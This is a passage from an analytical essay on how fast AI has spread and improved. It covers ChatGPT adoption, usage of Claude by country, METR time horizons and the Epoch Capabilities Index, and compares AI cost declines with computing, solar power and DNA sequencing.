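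The internet had no such ready audience. Our World in Data's *The Internet's history has just begun* reports that almost half of Americans were online in 2000, while 93% of people in East Asia and the Pacific and 99% of those in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa were not. Telephone and cable companies, and later mobile operators, had to build the connections first. BOND also counts the internet's growth from 1990, before the first web browser, when about half a percent of the world was online. It counts the ChatGPT app's growth from May 2023, six months after ChatGPT launched on the web. The chart mostly shows the difference between building a network and releasing an app on an existing one.

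### Other apps on the same phones

Other apps are a useful comparison because they could reach people through the same phones and networks. If phones and networks were enough to explain ChatGPT's growth, other free services of the same period should have grown about as fast.

Most services built on existing networks and devices did not spread as quickly as ChatGPT. Meeker and colleagues rank sixteen services launched since 2000 by the time they took to reach 100 million users, from Netflix at 10.3 years to ChatGPT at 0.2 years, or a little over two months. TikTok, which is also free and available on phones, comes second. Social apps have a further advantage because each user has a reason to bring in friends. ChatGPT's lead over them is more impressive because a chatbot works just as well for someone whose friends don't use it.

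The chart leaves out Threads, Meta's rival to Twitter, which launched in July 2023 and had more than 100 million sign-ups within five days. People could log in with their Instagram accounts and bring along the list of people they followed, so Threads started with even more already in place than ChatGPT had. Daily use fell steeply within weeks but later recovered. Clubhouse, an audio chat app with long waiting lists in early 2021, faded within about a year and never recovered.

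Sign-up records are therefore weak evidence about a technology. When billions of people can try something for free, many will, and the record tends to be broken every few years as more people come online. Comparing ChatGPT only with earlier successes also leaves out the thousands of apps that had access to the same networks but attracted few users.

Continued use is better evidence, because people can drop a free trial as easily as they start one. In the American surveys by Bick and colleagues, about 85% of the people who used generative AI for their jobs in the third quarter of 2024 had done so in the previous week. In the second quarter of 2026 the share was 87%, although the group had grown by more than a third. If the newer users were only trying it out, the share should have fallen. In late 2026, four years after launch, ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, about 19% of everyone online.

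AI has kept its users, unlike the apps that faded, but so have WhatsApp and Instagram, and few people would call either a general-purpose technology. What people use AI for and what it adds to their work are better grounds for calling it one than how many people keep using it.

### Where people use it

If lack of access were the main thing holding people back, AI use should closely follow internet connections. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, using a sample of a million conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by their employer, Anthropic. They divided each country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population. A score of 1 means that a country uses Claude in proportion to its working-age population.

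For Claude use per person, Israel scored 7, Singapore 4.6 and the United States 3.6, while India scored 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. Across countries, 1% higher output per person was associated with 0.7% more use per person. A country ten times as rich as another would therefore typically use Claude about five times as much per person.

Internet access explains some of the gap in AI use between rich and poor countries. According to the ITU's 2026 figures, 93% of people in high-income countries are online, about three times the 32% in low-income countries. But the average working-age American uses Claude about 18 times as much as the average Nigerian. Nigeria is not among the poorest countries, so more than 32% of its people are probably online. Even at 32%, online Americans would use Claude about six times as much as online Nigerians.

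Appel and colleagues suggest several other causes, including the number of office jobs, regulation, and how much people know about AI or trust it. Many of these are correlated with income, and the study does not separate their effects. Kuwait is hard to fit into any simple account, since it is rich and well connected but falls in the bottom quarter of countries, along with Ghana and Rwanda.

Use of Claude varies just as widely within the United States, where people have broadly similar phones and networks. Utah uses Claude 3.8 times as much as its share of the country's working-age population would suggest, and the lowest-scoring state about 0.2 times as much, which is again a factor of 18. Income accounts for less than half of the variation between states.

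Programmers use Claude so heavily that it is not typical of all AI. Coding made up 36% of the conversations worldwide and more than half of those in India. The index also counts conversations rather than users, so one heavy user weighs as much as many light ones. A more widely known chatbot may have spread more evenly. Still, the data suggest that an internet connection makes AI use possible but has little effect on how much people use it.

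### Didn't every wave use the one before?

Even if AI spread quickly because networks and devices already existed, a skeptic could argue that this doesn't make it special. PCs ran on the electric grid, and early internet users dialed in over telephone lines. In 1996 the world had 740 million telephone lines and 260 million PCs but only 56 million internet users, so the early internet also had far more equipment available than it used.

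BOND reproduces a Morgan Stanley chart that fits this view. American households took 42 years to reach 50% take-up in the "Second Industrial Revolution", 20 in the PC era, 12 for the desktop internet and 6 for the mobile internet. If each wave takes about half as long as the last, fast AI take-up continues the pattern. But the chart's figure for AI, "3 years?", is extrapolated from the other four, so it isn't evidence for the pattern. The guess was fairly close, as more than half of American adults were using generative AI within three and a half years of ChatGPT's release.

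The usual reply is that AI users already had more of what they needed. Someone buying a PC in 1984 already had electricity but had to pay for nearly everything else. An internet user in 1996 might already have owned a PC and a telephone line, but still had to pay for a modem and a subscription. First-time users of a free chatbot usually paid nothing extra. Many more people could also start this way. The world's 260 million PCs in 1996 were enough for less than 5% of its people, whereas about 74% were online by 2025.

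Lightwave's *Global development of Internet to continue* (1998) reports that the ITU expected demand for the internet to create a need for new telephone lines, as was already happening in Sweden, Finland and the United States. Early internet users were filling up the telephone network and paying to extend it, whereas hardly anyone has had to order a second broadband line to use a chatbot.

This reply seems right to me for consumers, but it makes AI different only in degree, and mobile phones show that a technology can spread very fast without relying much on existing networks or devices. Operators had to put up masts and customers had to buy handsets, yet subscriptions rose from 11 million in 1990 to 472 million in 1999, doubling about every 20 months. ChatGPT could use networks and devices that were already in place, but it has grown slightly more slowly than that since late 2025, though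 from a larger base. In Uganda, forecasters had expected about 10,000 mobile customers, but there were 87,000 by the end of 1999. Prepaid cards helped, because most Ugandans would not have qualified for a subscription. By 2009, ITU was calling the mobile phone "the most rapidly adopted technology in history", much as others now describe AI.

Existing networks and devices can't speed up first use much further. Once people own everything they need to try a new technology, there is no entry cost left to remove. Firms still have to rearrange work and retrain people, as David described in electrified factories, and already having phones and broadband doesn't do that for them.

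## Has AI's own improvement sped up?

Phones and broadband help explain how quickly people tried ChatGPT, but not how quickly the models behind it improved. Two records track that improvement over several years. METR's series of time horizons covers mostly software tasks, while Epoch AI's index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), combines results from many tests into a single score for each model. Both have risen faster since 2024 than before. It is less clear whether they are still accelerating, or how well they reflect what the models can do outside a test.

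### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first measures how long each task takes a person. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, gives them the same instructions as the AI, and asks them to work as fast as they can. These professionals have an average of about five years of relevant experience, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, an average that one very slow person doesn't distort much. Each model then tries every task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated.

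METR fits a curve to the results, which has roughly this form:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success at a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the task length at which p = 1/2. If β is 1, a model with a four-hour horizon will succeed at 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks.

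The AI usually finishes a task several times faster than the person does. The person is also new to the project, so an employee who knows the code might need much less time. The 50% chance is an average across tasks, and the model's chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. METR found that GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

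### From seven months to under four

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) introduced a method for measuring the length of tasks AI can complete, and found that this length had been doubling about every seven months since 2019 for the leading models. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) estimated a doubling time of around 135 days for 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically.

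In January 2026 METR revised its set of tasks and re-estimated the trend. The table gives the doubling times from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

| Models included | Original 170 tasks | Revised 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 on | 196 days | 196 days |
| From 2023 on | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 on | 109 days | 89 days |

With either set of tasks, the doubling time gets shorter when the earlier models are left out, which is what an acceleration looks like. But the choice of tasks matters too. For models from 2023 on, changing the tasks cut the doubling time by a fifth, although the two sets of models were mostly the same. On the revised tasks, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, which made the line between them steeper. (The first row shows no difference partly because METR didn't retest the models from before 2023.)

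In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days. That is about half the seven months in the 2025 paper, but longer than the 89 days METR had estimated in January for models from 2024 on. The tasks changed again between January and November, so the longer figure doesn't show a slowdown. But it does make the fall from seven months to 3.6 weak evidence that doubling times kept shrinking during 2026.

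The longest horizon for a public model is now 27 hours, or a little over three working days, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a work week, which seems to be a generous rounding. A year earlier, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5.3 hours, which implies a doubling about every five months, slower than the rate Kinniment and colleagues found. Horizons measured on different sets of tasks aren't comparable enough to settle which rate is right.

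Forecasters have also had trouble with this. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. In March she called that forecast much too conservative, because METR had just measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours) (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). With November's figure of 27 hours, the January forecast looks nearly right.

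### How firm the horizons are

METR's measurements are weakest for long tasks. In January, its set had 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, but people had completed and timed only five of them. METR estimated how long the others would take. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks, and the November update added longer ones.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a LessWrong forum post of November 29, tested how much METR's results depend on its human timings. METR treats each timing as exact, even where few people or none finished the task. ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in the timings through to the final results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were much less certain. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to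 47%, and a consistent timing error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

This is because if every human timing is too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor too, and the doubling time stays the same. The trend would be wrong only if the error grew or shrank with the length of the task. ErnestScribbler suggests this could happen if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, and has asked METR for the data to check. If METR did, the long tasks are harder than their timings suggest, and horizons have been growing faster than METR reports.

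Adding an hour to the length of task a model can complete, or doubling that length, may also not always require the same improvement in the model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of the time a task takes a human. Between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Progressing from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

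The leading models crossed most of that easy stretch just when progress seemed to speed up. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about five minutes on METR's revised tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released nine months later, had a horizon of about an hour. The tasks may therefore account for some of the apparent acceleration in 2024. Growth since then has been on tasks where each doubling is harder, so it is better evidence of fast progress.

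### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single test usually can't show a long trend. Weak models all score near zero on it and strong ones near 100%, and models improve so fast that few of them fall in between. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, got around this by joining about 40 tests into one scale. They assume that each model has a capability C, and that each test has a difficulty D and a slope a. For a test on which guessing scores nothing, the expected score is

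score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. A computer then finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores. Two models can be compared even if they never took the same test, as long as other models' scores link the tests they did take. Chess ratings similarly allow comparisons between players who have never met.

Epoch AI's public version of the index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On this scale, GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023 and Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number oversimplifies capability. The index also shares the faults of its tests, including the chance that a company has tuned its models to do well on them.

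### Reasoning models

Both records sped up around the time OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, often at great length, and can try an approach, notice a mistake and start again. Developers train it largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. This works best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers.

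In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), Epoch AI tested for a speed-up on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index it built from several mathematics tests, and another it built from WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning programs for unusual problems. It fitted eight curves to each measure, where y is the score and t is time.

| Curve | Form | What it means |
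|---|---|---|
| Single straight line | y = a + bt | Steady progress |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | Reasoning models follow their own trend |
| Broken line | At most one change of slope | One lasting change of pace |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Slight, continuing acceleration |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Pace rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p | Continuing acceleration, at a rate set by p |
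| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | Pace rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Progress becomes infinite at date t₀ |

When METR's time horizon is plotted on a logarithmic scale, a straight line means the horizon doubles at a constant rate, and an exponential curve means each doubling takes less time than the last.

A flexible curve will nearly always fit past data better than a straight line, so the researchers tested each curve on data that hadn't been used to fit it. They fitted it to the early models only, measured how far off its predictions were for models released in the next six months, then added one more model and repeated the process. They also prepared the data in four ways, for instance by counting only record-setting models or only the main numbered releases, and left out observations in turn to see whether a different curve would predict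 best.

The ECI, METR's horizons and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across these three, separate trends for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump in performance and then improved about two to three times as fast as the others. WeirdML V2 showed no speed-up, and a single straight line fitted it best. It allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, a setup that developers haven't focused on in training. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would be hard to detect.

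The reasoning split had some advantage over the other curves because the researchers already knew when reasoning models had appeared. Several of the accelerating curves also did well on individual measures, so the test supports a speed-up much more strongly than any particular shape. The date of the speed-up is also uncertain. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that the ECI's growth rate rose by 90% in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model came out, and that METR's rose by 40% in October. Reasoning also arrived together with heavier reinforcement learning and more computing power spent on each answer, and Epoch AI doesn't try to separate their effects.

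### From scores to ability

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems, shows how quickly a test can go from nearly impossible to nearly solved. The best score on Tier 4, its hardest level, was about 5% when it launched in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to the Chinese technology site QbitAI in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

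That is a huge improvement in fourteen months, but it isn't evidence of acceleration. When scores follow an S-shaped curve, a model that improves steadily will seem to make no progress near zero, rise quickly through the middle and then level off near 100%. FrontierMath also has answers that a computer can check, and reasoning models should do best on that type of test. Most of the tests behind the three measures that sped up are of the same type, and Epoch AI warns that its result may not hold for other kinds of work.

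Whether progress appears to speed up also depends on the units. Nobody knows whether the ten points from 150 to 160 on the ECI represent as much extra ability as the ten from 120 to 130. Stretching the upper part of the scale would make a straight line curve upward without any change in the models. METR's hours are easier to understand but involve a similar choice. A steady doubling curves upward on a chart marked in hours but forms a straight line on one marked in doublings.

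Comparisons that depend only on which model scored higher avoid this problem, and they also favor reasoning models. The reasoning model o1-mini scored 136.6 on the ECI in September 2024. No model without reasoning passed that score until OpenAI released GPT-4.5 at the end of February 2025, more than five months later. By then the best reasoning model was at 142.7.

METR's November update includes some tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's researchers found useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, welcomed the new tasks and wasn't surprised by the results. Epoch AI got a similar result when it gave six models tasks that its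 own staff do, as described in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). None of the models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

These results show how good the models are at such work but not how fast they are improving, since a model can fall short of a professional standard and still be far better than last year's. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are getting better at hard-to-score tasks too. But nobody has a record of models' performance on such tasks that goes back to 2023, so the acceleration remains untested for much of what people do at work.

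### Benchmarks and work inside the companies

OpenAI and Google have published figures on how their models do with real work inside the two companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) compares these figures with benchmark results. He reports that, at 80% reliability, the horizon implied by a model's test scores was 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured internally and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best public model of September 2026, he estimates a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

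Naam got the 26.7 hours by converting ECI scores into time horizons; METR didn't measure it. Critics objected that the ECI might be the wrong starting point. The size of the gap does depend on what goes into the conversion, since it is about four times larger when Naam uses the best public model than when he uses the same models as the companies did.

Critics also suggested that some of the internal tasks may be impossible, perhaps because they depend on information that nobody has. This could greatly shorten the 80% horizon. On METR's curve with β = 1, the 80% horizon is normally a quarter of h. It drops to a sixteenth of h if 15% of tasks at every length are impossible, and if 20% are, the model has no 80% horizon at all. A moderate share of impossible tasks could therefore account for much of the gap. A third objection, that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies, is less convincing,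 because its best public model was less than a point ahead of OpenAI's on the ECI in June 2026.

Even so, Naam is probably right that a long benchmark horizon is a poor guide to the length of an ordinary work assignment that someone can safely hand to an AI. METR has found that models do worse on messier tasks, and it writes that horizons for all valuable work probably "range over several orders of magnitude". A 33-fold gap, which is about one and a half orders of magnitude, would fit within that range.

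Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the METR trend would predict, or than *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid AI progress, had forecast. If that continues, the benchmarks overstate the rate of progress as well as its level. But in only four months, the horizon would have slightly more than doubled at METR's rate, and a change in the mix of tasks that staff gave the models could hide an increase of that size. METR's comparison across fields found different horizons but similar exponential trends.

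### One step up, or more?

AI progress sped up with the first reasoning models and has stayed faster, rather than jumping once and returning to its old pace. In data from September 2026, Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since those models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Fourteen points is slightly more than the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

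Epoch AI describes the faster trend as a straight line, and its published scores mostly fit one. The best score rose by about 15 points a year both from o1-mini to GPT-5 in August 2025 and from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Splitting the period in October 2025 instead suggests a second acceleration, from about 13 points a year to 18. However, no other model had beaten Fable 5 by the end of August 2026, and including those months lowers the later rate to about 14.

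The best evidence that acceleration is continuing comes from inside Anthropic. In its assessment of the company, METR used an internal version of the ECI that also covers unreleased models. Cotra summarizes the finding as showing that progress was about twice as fast from October 2025 to October 2026 as in the year before. The range was wide, about 1.3 to 3 times according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the published chart and found that it also fits one large jump, when Anthropic introduced its bigger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before.

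The public scores show a similar speed-up at Anthropic. Its best model's score rose by about 13 points a year from October 2024 to September 2025, and by about 22 points a year from then until June 2026. But Anthropic was three points behind OpenAI at the start of the second period and slightly ahead at the end, so roughly a quarter of its gain came from overtaking OpenAI. That part of the gain didn't raise the best public score, which helps explain how Anthropic could speed up so much while the best score stayed on its trend line.

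The public record therefore fits a jump in the pace of progress in late 2024, with a steady pace since then, better than it fits continuing acceleration. Another large change should be detectable in the index fairly soon, because Ho and colleagues could reliably detect a doubling of the pace within two to three months in simulated data. Epoch AI's straight-line projection puts the best public model at about 169 in early December 2026, with a 90% range of 165 to 175, so a score well above 175 would be a clear sign that progress had sped up again.

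## Is AI improving faster than earlier technologies did?

AI models have improved faster since 2024 than they did before, but it is hard to compare their progress with that of transistors, solar panels or DNA sequencers because the units differ. Engineers count the transistors on a chip, energy companies quote a price per watt, and AI researchers report test scores. The best models gain about 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which can't be converted into a percentage because the index has no natural zero. Time horizons, which measure the length of tasks AI can complete, do have a growth rate, roughly tenfold a year on METR's latest estimate. Moore's law gives a rate of 1.4-fold a year, but it measures transistors rather than hours of programming, and doubling the transistors on a chip doesn't double its usefulness.

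It makes more sense to compare prices with prices, and quantities with quantities, such as how much of a technology the world installs.

### Computing, solar power and DNA

The longest price record is for computing. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, Nordhaus (2007) gathered data on about 250 devices, from mechanical adding machines to the PCs of 2006, and estimated the cost of a standard set of calculations on each. He compared these with the cost of calculating by hand, based on a person who takes seven seconds to add two five-digit numbers with pencil and paper. After adjusting for inflation, the same calculations cost about seven trillion times less in 2006 than by hand.

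Nordhaus gives logarithmic rates of decline. A rate r means that a dollar buys e^r times as much computing each year, which gives these factors:

| Period | Computing per dollar, yearly factor |
|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 1.0 |
| 1945–1955 | 1.6 |
| 1955–1965 | 1.5 |
| 1965–1975 | 1.4 |
| 1975–1985 | 1.2 |
| 1985–1995 | 2.1 |
| 1995–2006 | 1.8 |

The rapid fall therefore began about twenty years before Intel co-founder Gordon Moore published his observation about transistors in 1965. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) finds that the fall has continued since Nordhaus's data end, though more slowly since the mid-2010s.

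Even for computers, the estimated rate of improvement depends heavily on how economists measure it. Between 1969 and 2004, the US government's price index for computers fell at a logarithmic rate of 23% a year relative to other prices, while Nordhaus's index fell at 50 to 58%. Over 35 years, the first rate makes computing about 3,000 times cheaper and the second at least 40 million times. Nordhaus measured how fast machines performed calculations, while the official statisticians priced the machines' components and features. Estimates of AI prices differ for similar reasons.

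Costs often fall by a steady percentage each year outside computing too. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) studied 53 technologies and found that costs tend to fall exponentially, at rates that vary by technology. Most of these rates are far below computing's. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) extended the 1977 to 2009 cost trend for electricity from home solar panels and forecast 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 and 2 cents in 2030, a fall of about 10% a year.

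DNA sequencing has been one of the fastest-improving technologies. Since 2001, the US National Human Genome Research Institute has tracked costs at the sequencing centers it funds, including labor, chemicals and machines but not data analysis. A human genome cost about $95 million in 2001 and about $500 in 2022, according to DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs*, which republishes the figures. That is a 190,000-fold fall, or 1.8-fold a year on average, about the same as computing after 1995. Moore's law, with a doubling every two years, would have given a fall of about 1,300-fold over the same period, not the roughly 100-fold that DataHub states.

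### Do prices fall with time or with output?

Moore's law, applied to prices, treats the decline as a matter of time. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright suggested that cost depends instead on experience, meaning how many units manufacturers have made so far. The two laws are

Moore: cost = B · e^(−mt)

Wright: cost = B · x^(−w)

where t is time, x is cumulative production, and B, m and w are constants that differ between technologies. Under Wright's law, cost falls by the same percentage each time cumulative production doubles. If w is 0.32, for instance, each doubling cuts the cost by 20%. Wright looked only at cheaper ways of building a fixed design, as *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out. Ford's Model T fits the law well, according to *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010).

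Nagy and colleagues tested Wright's law, Moore's law and four others on 62 technologies by checking each law's forecasts against later data. Wright's law did best, but Moore's was close behind. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law.

Moore's law and Wright's law are hard to tell apart because production usually grows exponentially. If cumulative production x grows as e^(gt), Wright's law becomes cost = B · e^(−wgt), which is Moore's law with m = wg. If production stopped growing, the cost would keep falling at the same rate under Moore's law, but the fall would slow down under Wright's.

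How unusual AI's price declines are depends on how fast its output has grown. Companies measure that output in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Meeker and colleagues quote Google as processing 480 trillion tokens a month in spring 2025, about 50 times as many as a year earlier, or 5.6 doublings. If the price of a given level of performance fell five- to tenfold over the same year, it fell 25 to 33% with each doubling of output, which is high but not unheard of in manufacturing. Microsoft's tokens grew only fivefold in a year. At that rate, the same price decline would be 50 to 63% per doubling, which would be extraordinary.

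Neither company represents the whole industry. Falling prices also lead people to use more tokens, so this arithmetic can't show whether growing use lowered prices or lower prices increased use. But if Wright's law applies to AI, existing phones and networks helped make it cheap as well as popular, because they allowed output to grow so quickly.

### Training compute

In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* compared the growth of training compute, then about fourfold a year, with the fastest growth of three earlier technologies. Mobile phone adoption doubled every year from 1980 to 1987, solar capacity grew 1.5-fold a year from 2001 to 2010, and human genome sequencing grew 3.3-fold a year from 2008 to 2015.

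The estimate for AI has since gone up. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on November 5, estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total. Mobile phone adoption grew only about 130-fold in its seven fastest years.

Epoch AI's 90% range for growth in the number of calculations used to train AI models is four- to sixfold a year. Growth between two well-known models was at the lower end. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 calculations to train, and Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released 28 months later, took about 5 × 10^26. That is 25 times as many, or fourfold growth a year. Grok 4's total is the highest of any model for which Epoch AI gives an estimate on that page, but companies now publish little about how they train their models, so larger runs may have gone unrecorded.

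A more serious problem is that training compute is a different kind of quantity from the other three. The figures for phones and solar panels are totals for a whole industry, whereas a record training run is one company's largest project. Its compute can grow because the company gives it a larger share of the available chips or lets it run for longer. Epoch AI estimates that the length of leading training runs has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Without longer runs, compute would have grown about 3.6-fold a year, not much faster than sequencing at its peak. Runs longer than about nine months probably don't make economic sense, and on current trends companies will reach that limit around 2027.

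Most of the growth in training compute comes from spending more money. Training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year, and cheaper computing accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.4.

The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is a fairer comparison with phones and solar panels. It has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. This is faster than phones or solar power at their peaks but slower than sequencing. The measure also includes improvements in the chips, whereas a count of phones ignores how good each phone is. Since performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year, spending on AI chips must have grown about 1.7-fold a year. That is slower than the growth in phones in the 1980s, though from a much larger base.

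The 1.49 figure is also the most comparable to Nordhaus's data, because both measure computing power per dollar after inflation. It suggests the hardware behind AI is improving more slowly than computers did between 1985 and 1995, when the factor was 2.1. The AI figure covers only about three years, though, and progress was uneven. Performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as customers moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's new generation of chips.

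### The price of running a model

Estimates of how fast AI model prices are falling range from less than twofold to 900-fold a year. Epoch AI published the highest estimates in 2025. For each of six tests, it chose a threshold, such as GPT-4's score, and tracked the price per token of the cheapest model that could reach it. The price of matching GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, fell 40-fold a year. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. By December 2024, Phi 4, a small Microsoft model, beat its score for 12 cents per million.

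Across all the tests and thresholds, prices fell by between nine and 900 times a year. The figure of 900 seems to come from matching GPT-4o on the same science questions. Epoch AI's price table lists just four models for that comparison, released over seven months. The price fell from $7.50 to 12 cents, or about 62-fold, and would reach roughly 900-fold only if the same pace continued for a full year. Epoch AI warns that the fastest falls are recent and may not last. The longest series in the table, which is more informative, tracks the price of matching GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad exam-style test. That price fell from $60 per million tokens in November 2021 to 7 cents in October 2024, or tenfold a year.

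Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found smaller falls. They looked at the cost of running a whole test, because reasoning models write so much before answering that an answer can cost more even when each token costs less. They fitted the equation

log(cost of the test) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(score) + β₂ · t

where logit(score) is the logarithm of the score divided by the share of wrong answers, and β₂ shows how the cost changes over time for the same score. The table gives their results for April 2024 to November 2025. The "best-value" models are those that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

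| Test | Best-value models, yearly fall | 90% interval | All models, yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8-fold |
| Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 | 1.6-fold |

The interval for software includes a price rise. Gundlach and colleagues attribute their lower numbers partly to counting tokens, and partly to testing nearly ten times as many models per test and covering a later period. Prices may have fallen unusually fast in the first year or two, when few companies sold such models.

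How fast the cost falls also depends heavily on the level of performance. On the science questions, it fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of scores but only 1.7-fold in the lowest. The first model to reach a high score is often large and expensive, and smaller models then catch up quickly. Developers can also train a small model on a large one's answers, which might raise the small model's score on a particular test more than its ability at other work. Low scores have been cheap to achieve for years, so their price has less room to fall.

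Other estimates are consistent with this. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months*, a post on LessWrong, implies a 64-fold fall each year. In its example from WeirdML, GPT-4 did a task for about 60 cents, and a later model got the same score for 0.14 cents. By contrast, *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) reports that token prices take 1.1 years to halve for economy models and 1.55 years for mid-tier ones, or yearly falls of 1.9-fold and 1.6-fold. Those rates track prices within a class of model, not the price of reaching a fixed score, and an economy model today can do far more than one from a few years ago.

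A five- to tenfold yearly fall in price is a reasonable middle estimate for AI, and it is much faster than the 2.1-fold of computing's best decade. But Nordhaus counted only hardware when he measured computing, while AI's figure also includes better software and price cuts forced by competition. Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate these effects using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so sellers have little room for extra profit. After allowing for cheaper chips, they found a remaining fall of about threefold a year, which they attribute to better algorithms. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still relied on that estimate in October 2026. Programs for older computers also became more efficient, so a price series that included those gains would show computing getting cheaper faster than Nordhaus's does.

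AI is also getting cheaper only at levels of performance that earlier models had already reached. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best model available rose three- to eighteenfold a year. In their example, if the price of computing falls tenfold but a slightly better answer needs a hundred times as much computing, the better answer costs ten times as much. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task on one set of puzzles when it ran its o3 model at a high setting. On the science questions, about half of the measured progress coincided with higher spending per test, though the share was much smaller in mathematics and software.

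### BOND's comparison with electricity and memory

Meeker and colleagues use their chart of the prices of electricity, computer memory and a 75-word ChatGPT answer to argue that AI is getting cheaper faster than earlier technologies did. The comparison depends on the year each line starts, because the rate at which prices fall changes a lot over time. On Nordhaus's figures, the cost of computing fell ninefold in the ten years from 1975 and about 1,700-fold in the ten years from 1985. The chart's ChatGPT line covers a new product's first few years, while the lines for electricity and memory start where the surviving records do, which may be at a later stage.

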